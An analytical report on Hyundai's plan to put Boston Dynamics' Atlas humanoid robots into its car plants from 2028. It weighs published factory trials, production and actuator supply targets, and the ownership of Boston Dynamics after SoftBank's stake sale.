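In November 2026, Google DeepMind, which also partners with Boston Dynamics on Atlas, announced results from two working Mercedes-Benz lines, in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line required, succeeding 96% of the time.

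Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) explains that one AI model, an "embodied reasoning" model, handled the workflow, while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Hyundai plans to divide the work similarly between the factory's software and Atlas.

DeepMind did not disclose most of what a factory manager would want to know. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese report, says that the company gave neither the number of attempts nor the line's cycle time, and that the project is still a proof of concept. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, from Slovenia, adds that DeepMind did not publish a comparison with people, the robots' speed, or how often somebody had to help them.

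The uncertainty in the robot's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is missing. If it succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99.5%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%.

### What 96% would mean on a one-minute line

A robot that supplies one part a minute and gets 96% right fails about 2.4 times an hour. That is about 38 failures over two eight-hour shifts, compared with about one at 99.9%. If a dolly has 20 slots and failures are independent, the robot would fill about 44% of dollies without a mistake (0.96^20).

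How bad this is depends on what counts as a failure, which DeepMind did not define. If the robot detects that it has dropped a bracket and signals for help, and a worker needs two minutes to fix the problem, one worker could just about look after ten robots, with 48 minutes of interruptions an hour. That might work if the dollies are filled far enough ahead of the line. If the robot instead puts the wrong bracket in a slot and continues, somebody has to check every dolly, which removes much of the saving.

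Some online commenters saw the problem too. One, quoted in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, wrote that the 4% failure rate is what counts on an assembly line.

Going from 96% to 99.9% means cutting failures by a factor of 40. If failures halved every three months from November 2026, a robot would reach 99.9% in about March 2028. If they halved every six months, it would get there in the middle of 2029. Nobody knows which pace is closer, and the last few failures are usually the strangest and hardest to remove. This is why a 2028 start is much easier to believe with people standing by than without them.

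### Tesla and Xiaomi

Tesla is the closest parallel to Hyundai, since it builds both the cars and the humanoid robot, Optimus. In 2024 Tesla showed Optimus sorting battery cells into trays and said it was testing the robot in one of its factories. Tesla has also made the most optimistic predictions. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Tesla would probably build several thousand of the robots that year and that he was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of it.

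A year later, in January 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way. It had done some basic tasks there, mainly to learn. Musk did not say how many robots were at work, for how many hours, or what their success rate was. ntv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026), a German overview published in August, described humanoids in carmakers' factories as still being tested.

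Hyundai's case for 2028 relies heavily on owning the robot company, the factories and the data. Tesla's experience shows that owning all three is not enough to keep a schedule, though it doesn't show that sequencing is too hard.

In China, the phone and car maker Xiaomi tried its own humanoids in its electric car factory and published unusually specific results in March 2026. The robots, which Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, compared to interns, loaded self-tapping nuts at a station in the casting workshop. They worked for three hours without human control, kept up with the line's fastest cycle of 76 seconds, and loaded the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2% of the time. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so roughly 14 failed, or one every 13 minutes.

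Xiaomi's result is useful because it includes both a success rate and a real production speed. But it comes from a short trial of a single task, reported by the robot's maker.

Direct comparisons between humanoid robots and human workers are rare. UBTech, whose Walker robots several Chinese carmakers have tried, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its latest model was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain jobs such as stacking boxes. The title of an August 2026 Carscoops article, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, suggests that robots still lagged behind people.

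| Plant and robot | Task | Robots and time | Speed | Success rate | Human help | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal for welding | 2 robots, 1,250 hours | About 72 parts an hour on average | Target above 99% | Target of none | Figure; Assembly Magazine |
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 03 | Parts sequencing | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | BMW; Automotive Manufacturing Solutions |
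| Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 | Sorting brackets in line order | Not given | Not given | 96% | Not given | Google DeepMind |
| Tesla, Optimus | Basic tasks, including sorting battery cells | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Tesla |
| Xiaomi, own humanoid | Loading nuts | 3 hours | 76-second cycle | 90.2% | Not given | Xiaomi |

### How these jobs compare with sequencing at the Metaplant

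The welding job at BMW was easier than sequencing in that the robots didn't have to choose among variants or follow a changing build order. They handled a few kinds of part that always went to the same fixture. But a part has to sit more accurately on a welding fixture than in a slot on a dolly. Timing also matters more, because the welding arm has to wait for the robot, while a sequencing robot can work ahead. The job therefore tested the robots' precision and endurance but not their ability to handle variety, which BMW left for Figure 03.

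Fitting nuts, as Xiaomi's robots did, is closer to assembly than to parts sequencing. The nuts are small and have to go on in the right position at the pace of the line. A 90% success rate at that task is arguably a better sign for sequencing than it looks.

Among the trials with published success rates, the Mercedes trial is the closest match to Hyundai's plan. Loose brackets are awkward to pick because they lie at all angles and can tangle, but they are light. Hyundai wants Atlas to handle heavy parts such as suspension struts, so a success rate with brackets is weak evidence of how well a robot would handle struts. Atlas can lift 30 kilograms repeatedly, while the earlier Apollo could lift 25 kilograms, according to Monitor. This gives Boston Dynamics an advantage in strength over that model, but Apptronik has not published its new robot's capacity.

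A container's height may affect a robot's success almost as much as its contents do. In July 2026, DeepMind tested the previous version of its model on Apollo with a different pair of hands. The robot succeeded in 76.3% of attempts to pick objects up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and only 45.7% from the floor, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Sequencing workers take parts from containers at all of these heights. The demonstration DeepMind released at the time, described in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, included putting a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf but did not show how often such a robot fails near the floor.

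### Within reach, or a long way from unattended work?

Two other carmakers are already trying sequencing with different robots and software, which is the best evidence that it is within reach. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions watched one of them do it, and the other scored 96% on lines that were building cars. The software is also improving quickly, and Hyundai has at least another year before Atlas is due to start. 智东西 reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded at closing a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from 0% for the earlier model, and at taking down a hanging cup 75% of the time, up from 29%.

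Monitor makes the best short case for caution by listing what DeepMind did not disclose. Even if a robot can do a job, a plant needs to know how fast it works and how much human help it needs before leaving it unattended, and companies with good figures usually publish them. The two BMW robots come closest to sustained production, but their 1,250 hours amount to less than four months of two-shift work for a single robot.

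Hyundai has promised to start using Atlas on proven processes from 2028. It could meet that promise by having a few robots sort parts away from the line while workers nearby fix any mistakes, which would go only a little beyond what BMW and Mercedes-Benz have already tried. Nothing published so far supports a plan to leave whole shifts of sequencing to humanoids that year.

There is less evidence that robots will be ready for component assembly by 2030. In the July tests, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, Humanoid.guide reports. Both tasks require a firm grip and a twist, but screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread, which makes it much closer to what a worker does with a bolt. DeepMind itself said handling objects with several fingers remains challenging. The November model may do better, but a robot would need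 to improve far more at fitting parts than at sorting them before a carmaker could put it on a moving line.

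## How many robots, and who will make them and their parts

Hyundai Motor Group has published plans to be able to build 30,000 robots a year and to put more than 25,000 Atlas robots to work in Hyundai and Kia plants around the world. News reports often merge the two figures. Hyundai has not disclosed how many robots the Metaplant will get, but a few, with people standing by, would be enough for a start in 2028.

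### What each figure counts

In August 2025, Hyundai Motor Group (2025) announced an American robotics facility "with an annual capacity of 30,000 units", and at CES in January 2026 it set 2028 as the target for that capacity. Neither announcement limited the figure to Atlas. In its coverage of the August 2026 investor day, Manufacturing Dive wrote that the US production starting in 2028 would include humanoids and other robots, so Spot and Stretch presumably count toward the 30,000.

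In a written interview in April 2026, Chung gave 2030 as the date for producing "up to 30,000 Atlas units annually", Asia Business Daily reported. He was probably referring to actual output of Atlas alone, not the factory's capacity to build 30,000 robots a year, because Hyundai Motor Company repeated the 2028 date for that capacity in August. The factory may build far fewer robots than that at first, so the 2030 date probably doesn't mean a two-year delay.

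The 25,000 figure comes from an investor session that JPMorgan Chase hosted in Boston on May 18, 2026. Kim Heung-soo, who runs the group's global strategy, said there that more than 25,000 Atlas robots would go to Hyundai and Kia production sites, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. The group wants to fill its own factories before it sells many robots to others. The Investor, a Korean business news site, noted that the session produced no detailed timeline. In September Lee gave only a loose one, writing of "about 25,000" robots worldwide "over the next few years".

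The Investor also calculated that the 25,000 robots would take up about 83% of the 30,000 Hyundai aims to build each year, but this compares a total with a yearly rate. A factory building only Atlas robots at full capacity would finish 25,000 in ten months, while one building 5,000 a year would need five years.

Once the group's plants had their 25,000 robots, they would mostly need replacements. Boston Dynamics designed Atlas to work for at least three years. Replacing the whole fleet every three to five years would take 5,000 to 8,300 robots a year, too few to keep a factory built to make 30,000 a year busy without outside customers.

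| Figure | What it counts | First source | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 a year | Capacity for robots of all kinds | Hyundai Motor Group, August 2025; date added at CES, January 2026 | 2028 |
| Up to 30,000 a year | Output of Atlas | Chung's interview, April 2026 | 2030 |
| More than 25,000 | Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide, in total | Investor session, May 2026 | None |
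| Undisclosed | Atlas robots at the Metaplant | None | First robots in 2028 |

The Metaplant might need dozens of robots for their first job, parts sequencing, and one or two thousand if the whole plan succeeds. These are rough estimates, and Hyundai has published neither. If one robot can supply one part per car on a line that builds a car a minute, sequencing 20 parts per car takes 20 robots, or perhaps 25 with spares for repairs and battery changes. Two such lines would need about 50. The group sells about seven million vehicles a year, so 25,000 robots would be one for every 280 vehicles. At that ratio, a Metaplant building 500,000 cars a year would have about 1,800.

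### Where reports went wrong

The eWeek headline *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028* gives 2028 as the date for the whole fleet, but that is the year the group plans to send the first robots to Georgia. Notebookcheck wrote that Hyundai would deploy 30,000 humanoids a year in its US car production, but that figure is how many robots a factory could make in a year, and it includes other kinds of robots.

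heise online's *Hyundai to deploy 25,000 Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics in factories* put all of the roughly 25,000 robots in American plants, citing The Korea Times. Lee's later article in the same newspaper describes the plan as worldwide, as does The Asia Business Daily's account of "Hyundai Motor and Kia's production sites", which names no country.

The American version is also hard to reconcile with the size of the factories. Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America said the group was aiming for US capacity of 1.2 million vehicles a year. At that capacity, 25,000 robots would mean one for every 48 vehicles made in a year, nearly six times the worldwide average. If they all went to the Metaplant, there would be more than six robots for every person who worked there at the end of 2025.

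### The order of the plants

Atlas is due at the Metaplant in 2028 and at Kia's Georgia plant in 2029. Kia's chief executive, Song Ho-sung, gave both dates at a separate investor event on the day of the Boston session, according to The Investor. The Asia Business Daily put the Kia date in the second half of 2029. *현대차그룹, 철강부터 로봇까지⋯美 밸류체인 완결 나선다* (최, 2026), from the Korean news site iNews24, lists Hyundai's Alabama plant after the Metaplant but gives no date for it. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced an aim of "further global expansion by 2030" but did not name countries.

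This order makes sense because the Metaplant is the newest of the three plants and has the training center next door. The Alabama and Kia plants opened well over a decade earlier, so their floors, racks and software will probably need more adapting. If Atlas starts in Georgia in January 2028, the group will have at least 18 months to learn from it before taking it to Kia.

But the order also makes 25,000 robots by 2030 unlikely. At the worldwide average of one robot for every 280 vehicles, all the American plants together would use about 4,300. Most of the rest would have to go to Korea and other countries, and the Korean union already objects to the plan.

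### Building Atlas in Massachusetts

For now, Boston Dynamics builds Atlas itself. In January the company said that it would begin producing the new version immediately at its headquarters and that it planned to add customers in early 2027. It did not say how many robots it would build in 2026. The only published figure comes from Particle.news, a site that automatically summarizes other outlets' stories. It mentions a Massachusetts pilot line that can produce up to 1,000 robots. Neither Boston Dynamics nor Hyundai appears to have confirmed this, and the line may build far fewer than that.

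In June Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that it would expand by converting a 323,000-square-foot (30,000-square-meter) building in Waltham, near its present headquarters, and would bring three nearby sites together there. The building will house research, training and manufacturing for Atlas, Spot and Stretch. The company plans to spend $100 million and create 1,250 jobs by 2033, and Massachusetts awarded it $25 million in incentives. It expects to occupy the building in stages from mid-2027 but has not given a production capacity.

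The first robots to work at the Metaplant in 2028 will therefore most likely come from Massachusetts. If they number in the dozens, Hyundai can put them to work in Georgia on schedule even if the much larger robot factory is late.

In the description of its products in the Waltham announcement, Boston Dynamics still called Atlas "currently in development", more than five months after production was to begin. The wording may be left over from an earlier description, but it is fair, because the robot's engineers still expect to change its hardware.

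### The planned robot factory

Hyundai has not announced a site, a separate budget or a construction start date for the 30,000-robot factory. Manufacturing Dive called the facility "unspecified" in August 2026. In September, more than a year after the first announcement, an official told Lee only that the group was "planning" it.

Georgia is the most likely site for the robot factory. Unnamed industry sources called the Metaplant the leading candidate, ahead of Massachusetts, in the Miami Herald's *Hyundai Motor Group accelerates Atlas humanoid robot production push*, a story translated from the Korean newspaper Asia Today. They argued that new robots could go straight from the factory into tests on real production lines. This is plausible, but the location was still undecided in the autumn, even though Axios had presented it as settled in January.

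The factory is part of the $26 billion that the group plans to invest in the United States from 2025 to 2028. The original plan was for $21 billion, including $9 billion for car production. An official said the $5 billion added in August 2025 would "primarily fund the new robotics plant", according to Telematics Wire, though some would go to cars, steel, autonomous driving and AI. Bisnow's *Hyundai Boosts U.S. Investment To $26B With New Robotics Facility* includes a similar statement from a Hyundai executive.

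If "primarily" means more than half, the factory will cost over $2.5 billion, or more than $83,000 for each robot it can build in a year. The Metaplant cost $7.6 billion and opened with capacity for 300,000 cars a year, or about $25,000 per car. Three times the cost per unit is odd for a robot factory, which has no paint shop or presses for body panels. The money probably pays for more than manufacturing, since the August 2025 announcement described a hub that would also handle design, testing and deployment. The budget might also include the actuator plant, but Hyundai has not broken it down.

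The steel mill in the same investment program has much firmer plans. 최's article gives its location (Louisiana), its cost ($5.8 billion), the owners' shares, and the dates for groundbreaking (September 4, 2026) and commercial operation (early 2029). Hyundai has published almost none of these details for the robot factory, which it wants to open before the mill.

The Metaplant took two years from groundbreaking to its first car, so a robot factory built at the same pace would have to break ground by the end of December 2026 to produce anything in 2028. Hyundai could go faster by putting up a simpler building or by converting an existing one, as Boston Dynamics is doing in Waltham. It could also start production in part of an unfinished site. The factory could still produce its first robot in 2028, but capacity for 30,000 that year looks doubtful unless the group has made more progress than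 it has announced.

Korea may eventually become a second source of robots and parts. The group plans to invest about 9 trillion won in a complex at Saemangeum, on the west coast, that includes a robot and parts manufacturing cluster, Asia Business Daily reported in April. The money would also pay for an AI data center, a hydrogen plant and a large solar farm. The report didn't say how many robots the cluster would make, so its output can't yet be counted toward the 30,000 robots.

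### Hyundai Mobis and the actuators

Hyundai Mobis will supply Atlas's actuators, the most expensive part of the robot. Jaehoon Chang, the group's vice chair, told reporters that actuators make up about 60% of a robot's material cost, according to InsideEVs. *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다* (함, 2026) gives a range of 40% to 60%.

Mobis has a confirmed order for Atlas actuators, but it told investors on October 30, 2026 that it would only begin building prototypes in November, at its research center in Uiwang, near Seoul. It will test their performance and reliability with Boston Dynamics and expects to start supplying actuators in 2028. The robots now training in Georgia presumably use actuators from somewhere else, so Hyundai will have to check that the skills they learn still work with the Mobis parts.

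Mobis also has little time to find out how long the new actuators last. Boston Dynamics engineers have used 20,000 hours as an example of an actuator's average life. Running one for that long would take more than two years, even around the clock, and January 2028 is 14 months after the first prototypes. Mobis can shorten the test by running many actuators at once under heavier loads, as carmakers do with other parts, but some kinds of wear may show up only after years in a factory.

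Mobis wants to make more of the robot's parts. According to *현대모비스, 램프사업 매각하고 로봇사업에 힘준다* (최, 2026), it is developing the hand with other companies in the group and bidding to supply the perception module, which senses the robot's surroundings. It is also doubling its robotics staff and selling its car lamp business, which had sales of about 2.5 trillion won in 2025, to the French company OP Mobility. Mobis said it was selling the business to concentrate its resources on future businesses, not to raise cash quickly.

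### Are 350,000 actuators enough?

At the May investor session, the group announced that Mobis would run an American plant with capacity for 350,000 actuators a year from 2028. But heise online put the capacity at about 300,000, and a week after the session Asia Today still described the plant as a possibility that industry officials had discussed.

Dividing 350,000 actuators by 30,000 robots gives 11.7 per robot. The Asia Business Daily wrote that each Atlas would have about ten, and The Investor cited industry officials who estimated more than ten. Both estimates are close enough to 11.7 that they may come from the same division.

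These figures are almost certainly too low. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, and a robot generally needs one motor for each. Some of these are small motors in the hands, where one motor can sometimes move several finger joints, so Atlas has fewer than 56 large actuators. Boston Dynamics does not appear to have published a total. The best clue is an example its engineers gave about repairs, in which a robot had 23 actuators of two types.

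| Actuators per robot | Robots a year from 350,000 actuators | Actuators needed for 30,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35,000 | 300,000 |
| 11.7 | 30,000 | 350,000 |
| 23 | 15,200 | 690,000 |
| 56 | 6,250 | 1,680,000 |

Each Atlas has 23 actuators, so the Mobis plant could supply enough for about 15,200 Atlas robots a year, half of the planned robot capacity. The plant would fall short even if all the robots were Spot robot dogs. Spot has three joints in each of its four legs, so 30,000 of them would need 360,000 actuators.

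Mobis may have counted only one of the two types, or the group may plan to get the rest from another factory. More likely, 350,000 is a starting capacity, and the group expects to build far fewer than 30,000 Atlas robots in the first year. That would also fit Chung's date of 2030. Mobis would then have to roughly double its actuator capacity within two years of opening the plant, and it has not announced a plan to do so.

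The shortage matters less for the 25,000 robots meant for Hyundai and Kia. The plant could make enough actuators for 15,200 robots a year, so it could equip all 25,000 in about 20 months if all its actuators went into these robots. But 함 reports that Mobis also wants to sell to other humanoid makers, and working robots will need replacement actuators. If each actuator lasted 20,000 hours, a fleet of 25,000 robots with 23 actuators each, working two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, would wear out about 115,000 actuators a year. That is a third of the plant's capacity, although Mobis could repair and reuse some of them.

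### Batteries, cameras and chips

Most of the other parts will also come from Korean companies. In the trade newspaper ETNews, 이 (2026) reported that Hyundai had settled the supply chain for mass production after development projects with candidate suppliers (*아틀라스 관절 현대모비스, 심장은 삼성SDI·LG엔솔*). Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution will make the batteries. Mobis, Namuga, MCNEX and Camsys will supply cameras, and Nvidia will supply the processor. *머리부터 관절까지···현대차그룹 아틀라스, 韓 부품사 시계 돈다* (권, 2026) also describes a supply chain that is Korean except for Nvidia's chips.

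The camera supplier may not be settled yet. Four days after ETNews named Mobis as the supplier of the main camera, Mobis told investors it was still bidding for the perception module. The two reports may be about different parts, since a perception module could contain several sensors and their electronics.

MCNEX and Camsys are to make cameras for Atlas's hands, which would remove one advantage BMW's Figure 03 has over Atlas. But a policy trained on the current Atlas would need further training to use the images from these cameras.

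With two battery makers, Hyundai can keep building robots if one of them has a problem. But ETNews reports that Mobis won the entire actuator order, so a single bad batch could stop production of Atlas and leave working robots without spares. A sole supplier with a large, steady order does have more reason to invest in a plant, and Mobis is part of Hyundai Motor Group.

Jackowski told Assembly Magazine that Boston Dynamics designed every component of the new Atlas to suit automotive supply chains. In the spring of 2026, Hyundai Motor Group set up an office to buy robot parts, including actuators, grippers and head modules, and to keep their cost down. Carmakers know how to buy large numbers of parts at consistent quality, which gives them an advantage over robotics start-ups.

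### From a pilot line to 30,000 a year

Boston Dynamics has not published its 2026 output, so the growth it needs can only be estimated. If it builds 100 robots in 2026, output has to grow about 17-fold in each of the next two years to reach 30,000 in 2028. If it builds 1,000, reportedly the most its pilot line can make, output still has to grow about 5.5-fold each year. Reaching 30,000 in 2030 instead would require much slower annual growth.

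| Year | 100 in 2026, 30,000 in 2030 | 1,000 in 2026, 30,000 in 2030 | 1,000 in 2026, 30,000 in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 420 | 2,300 | 5,500 |
| 2028 | 1,700 | 5,500 | 30,000 |
| 2029 | 7,200 | 12,800 | 30,000 |
| 2030 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Growth per year until then | 4.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 5.5-fold |
| Year of the 25,000th robot | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 |

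Even with the slower growth, Boston Dynamics would have to produce robots much faster than it has before. In January it said it had deployed more than 2,000 Spot and Stretch robots over five years, an average of about 400 a year. Making 30,000 a year would be about 75 times that rate.

Other robot makers' results are mixed. AgiBot, a Chinese company, announced its 1,000th robot in January 2025 and its 5,000th that December, so it built about 4,000 in a year. That is close to the fourfold growth Boston Dynamics would need from a base of 100. But AgiBot would have to sustain that growth for several years to match the plan, and its total includes small humanoids and wheeled robots. Tesla's results are less encouraging, since its Optimus robot was still in research and development in January 2026.

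Assembling the robots should not be Hyundai's main obstacle. Making 30,000 a year over 250 days of two eight-hour shifts means finishing one every eight minutes, while a fast car plant finishes a much larger product every minute. Tsai (2026) reports in *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production* that the group created a team in October to oversee its robotics strategy as it speeds up plans to mass-produce and sell Atlas.

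It is harder to know when the design will be good enough to build in such numbers. On the fastest schedule in the table, Boston Dynamics would make 5,500 robots in 2027, before Atlas had done any regular production work at the Metaplant. If a weak joint or a badly placed camera then came to light in the first months in Georgia, the company would have to fix thousands of robots instead of dozens. Hyundai would do better to keep output low until the first robots have worked there for some time, even if that delays reaching 30,000 a year until 2030 or later.

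## Who owns Boston Dynamics, and what the ownership changes

Hyundai Motor Group can decide how fast Boston Dynamics builds robots because the group's companies and its executive chair, Euisun Chung, together own about 90% of it. Chung personally owns a quarter of that holding. In July 2026 the only other owner, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, used a contractual right to sell them the rest.

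### The purchase from SoftBank

Hyundai announced in December 2020 that it would buy an 80% stake in Boston Dynamics. The deal valued the whole company at $1.1 billion, according to Boston Dynamics' *OPENING A NEW CHAPTER IN THE ROBOTICS AND MOBILITY INDUSTRY* (2020). *Hyundai eyes smart mobility with Boston Dynamics acquisition* (Kim, 2021) gives the price of the stake as $880 million. The deal closed on June 21, 2021 (SoftBank, 2021).

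Hyundai Motor bought 30% of Boston Dynamics, Hyundai Mobis 20%, Hyundai Glovis 10% and Chung himself 20%, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor Completes Acquisition of Global Robotics Company 'Boston Dynamics'*. Chung paid 238.9 billion won, about a fifth of the company's value at the time, so he bought at roughly the same price per share as the companies he runs.

SoftBank kept 20% of Boston Dynamics and a put option, the right to make the Hyundai side buy its remaining shares if the company had not gone public in the United States in time. Hyundai received a call option, the right to make SoftBank sell. *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목* (양, 2026) reports that SoftBank had 30 days from June 21, 2026 to use its option, after which Hyundai had about 30 days to use its own.

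### From 80% to 90%

Boston Dynamics has raised money since 2021 by issuing new shares, which the Hyundai side bought. This cut SoftBank's stake from 20% to 9.65%. If SoftBank neither bought nor sold shares in that time, the total number of shares would have grown by a factor of 2.07 (20/9.65), and more than half of today's shares would have been issued since 2021.

| Owner | June 2021 | July 2026 | If the planned purchase closes |
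|---|---|---|---|
| HMG Global | 50% (held directly by Hyundai Motor and Mobis) | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| Euisun Chung | 20% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 10% | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 20% | 9.65% | 0% |

The July figures come from *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) and add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding. HMG Global is an investment company that Hyundai Motor, Kia and Mobis own together.

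Reports in January 2026, when Atlas appeared at CES, gave Hyundai's stake as 88%, but that figure most likely dates from the end of 2024. Glovis bought one-eighth of the group's holding in 2021 and still has one-eighth of it. Its stake rose from 10.95% to 11.25% during 2025, according to Bizhankook's *Boston Dynamics' Valuation Approaches 30 Trillion Won*. Multiplying those figures by eight gives a group stake of 87.6% before the year's share issue and 90% after it.

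The 88% and 90% figures both include Chung's own shares. The group's companies themselves own about 68% of Boston Dynamics. According to 양, Hyundai Motor owns 28%, Kia 17.2% and Mobis 11.3%. Someone who buys Hyundai Motor shares for the robots is therefore investing in a company that owns only slightly more of Boston Dynamics than Chung, its chair, does.

### SoftBank sells the rest

Before SoftBank exercised its option, the Korean press had discussed Samsung Electronics and Google as possible investors in Boston Dynamics. By June 19, Newsway was reporting that Chung would tighten his control instead. The same day, *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the price as $325 million, citing a newspaper report. Korean reports put it at about 500 billion won, roughly the same amount.

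Hyundai Motor Group (2026) confirmed on July 16 that SoftBank had exercised the option but did not disclose the price. It said existing agreements would determine how the shareholders divided the shares, and that the purchase still needed approvals and settlement. Three days later, Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* that HMG Global, Chung and Glovis were considering a split in proportion to their current holdings, under which Chung would pay about 120 billion won.

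Neither side appears to have announced that the sale has closed. A Reuters story published by KSL in mid-September, *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*, still listed Glovis's stake as about 11%. A completed purchase would have raised it to 12.5%. Hyundai will almost certainly get the shares, since both sides had agreed to the options in advance, but full ownership was still a plan that month.

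### Why the price is so far below brokers' estimates

If 9.65% of Boston Dynamics costs $325 million, the whole company is worth about $3.4 billion, or a little over 5 trillion won. Samsung Securities put market estimates of the company's value at 50 to 100 trillion won, roughly ten to twenty times as much.

The main reason is probably that SoftBank and Hyundai set the terms in their original agreement, when the company was worth $1.1 billion and Atlas was a research project, instead of negotiating a price in 2026. They have not published the formula. SoftBank's 20% was worth $220 million at the 2021 price, which would grow to about $323 million in five years at 8% a year. That would fit a formula of the original price plus a fixed return, but it could be a coincidence.

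SoftBank also had little to gain by holding out. If it had let its option to sell lapse, Hyundai could have used its call option a few weeks later. SoftBank also needs cash. 양 reports that it has put $64 billion into OpenAI and sold its Nvidia shares and other stock to concentrate on AI.

The brokers are valuing a business that doesn't exist yet. IBK Securities thinks Boston Dynamics could be worth 141 trillion won by 2030. According to *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 '3만대 양산' 먼저* (송, 2026), that estimate assumes the company will sell 65,000 robots that year, more than twice what Hyundai's planned American factory could build. If an investor gives that outcome a one-in-ten chance and expects the shares to be worthless otherwise, the company's expected value in 2030 is 14 trillion won, or about 8 trillion today if the investor wants a 15% annual return. Different views of the chance of success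 can therefore explain most of the gap between the contract price and the brokers' figures.

Glovis's 2025 investment implies a value for Boston Dynamics of between 3 and 4 trillion won, if SoftBank bought none of the new shares. In that case, the 89.1 billion won Glovis invested bought roughly 2.5% of the enlarged company. Bizhankook divided the same investment by the 0.3-point rise in Glovis's stake to get a popular but mistaken estimate of about 30 trillion won, which Lee also gives as the company's market value. That calculation leaves out the many new shares Glovis had to buy just to keep its stake from shrinking as the total number grew. The owners set the price of the new shares among themselves, so the lower value isn't a market price either, but it is much closer to what SoftBank is getting.

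### Losses, and who has paid for them

Boston Dynamics lost 528.4 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025, according to a Glovis filing. 송 says the filing puts total losses from 2021 to 2025 at 1.76 trillion won, so 2025 accounted for almost a third. The 2025 loss was larger than the price of SoftBank's entire remaining stake.

The owners have covered the losses with new capital. 설 reports that Chung will have invested about 800 billion won in total once he buys his part of SoftBank's shares. Subtracting that purchase and his original investment leaves about 440 billion won for the share issues in between. If he always took a quarter of the new shares, as the stable proportions suggest, the Hyundai side invested about 1.76 trillion won in them, almost exactly what the company lost.

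Three more years like 2025 would cost another 1.6 trillion won by the end of 2028, before any spending on a robot factory. With SoftBank gone, that money has to come from the group, Chung, lenders, new investors or a listing. In *Hyundai Motor Group moves to make Boston Dynamics a full subsidiary*, Jung (2026) was already asking in June about a further share issue.

### What control gives Hyundai

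A robotics start-up that lost this much would have to persuade new investors every year or two that customers were coming, but Boston Dynamics' first customer is its parent. The company could also test and train Atlas at Hyundai's factory before the robot was for sale. 송 points out that Hyundai's plants let Boston Dynamics put many robots to work, and learn from them, before it wins a large outside customer.

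Full ownership adds little to Hyundai's control of Boston Dynamics, because it already had 90% of the shares, although Hyundai said the purchase would help it make decisions faster. The sale mainly removes the last outside shareholder, SoftBank. Because SoftBank had no other business in the group, it had a reason to object if Boston Dynamics issued shares too cheaply or sold robots to Hyundai at a loss.

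Hyundai's control of Boston Dynamics also makes a deployment in Georgia harder to interpret. A carmaker with no stake in the company would end a trial of robots that cost more than they saved, but Hyundai might sensibly continue one because the data and publicity help a company it owns. A repeat order from a rival carmaker would therefore be much better evidence that Atlas was worth its price than its use at the Metaplant in 2028.

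### A year of changes at the top

According to former employees, the owners have been patient with losses but not with the pace of work. Robert Playter, who joined Boston Dynamics in 1994 and became chief executive in 2019, stepped down in February 2026. The company said he planned to retire (Wessling, 2026, *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*), and its chief financial officer, Amanda McMaster, took over temporarily. The chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer then left too. Chief technology officer Aaron Saunders had already gone to Google DeepMind.

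Former employees told the news site Semafor that the board had pushed executives out because the company's lead over its competitors was narrowing. They also described pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai sooner (Jones (2026), in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*). A spokesperson said the changes would prepare the company to mass-produce robots. Both accounts could be true, since a board that wanted mass production might well replace people who had spent decades running a research company.

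The same former employees said Boston Dynamics was making about four Atlas robots a month in early 2026. That is about 48 a year, and output would have to grow fivefold every year to reach 30,000 in 2030. At the time, the company was switching from the prototype to the product version and said it was scaling up quickly, so the rate has probably risen since.

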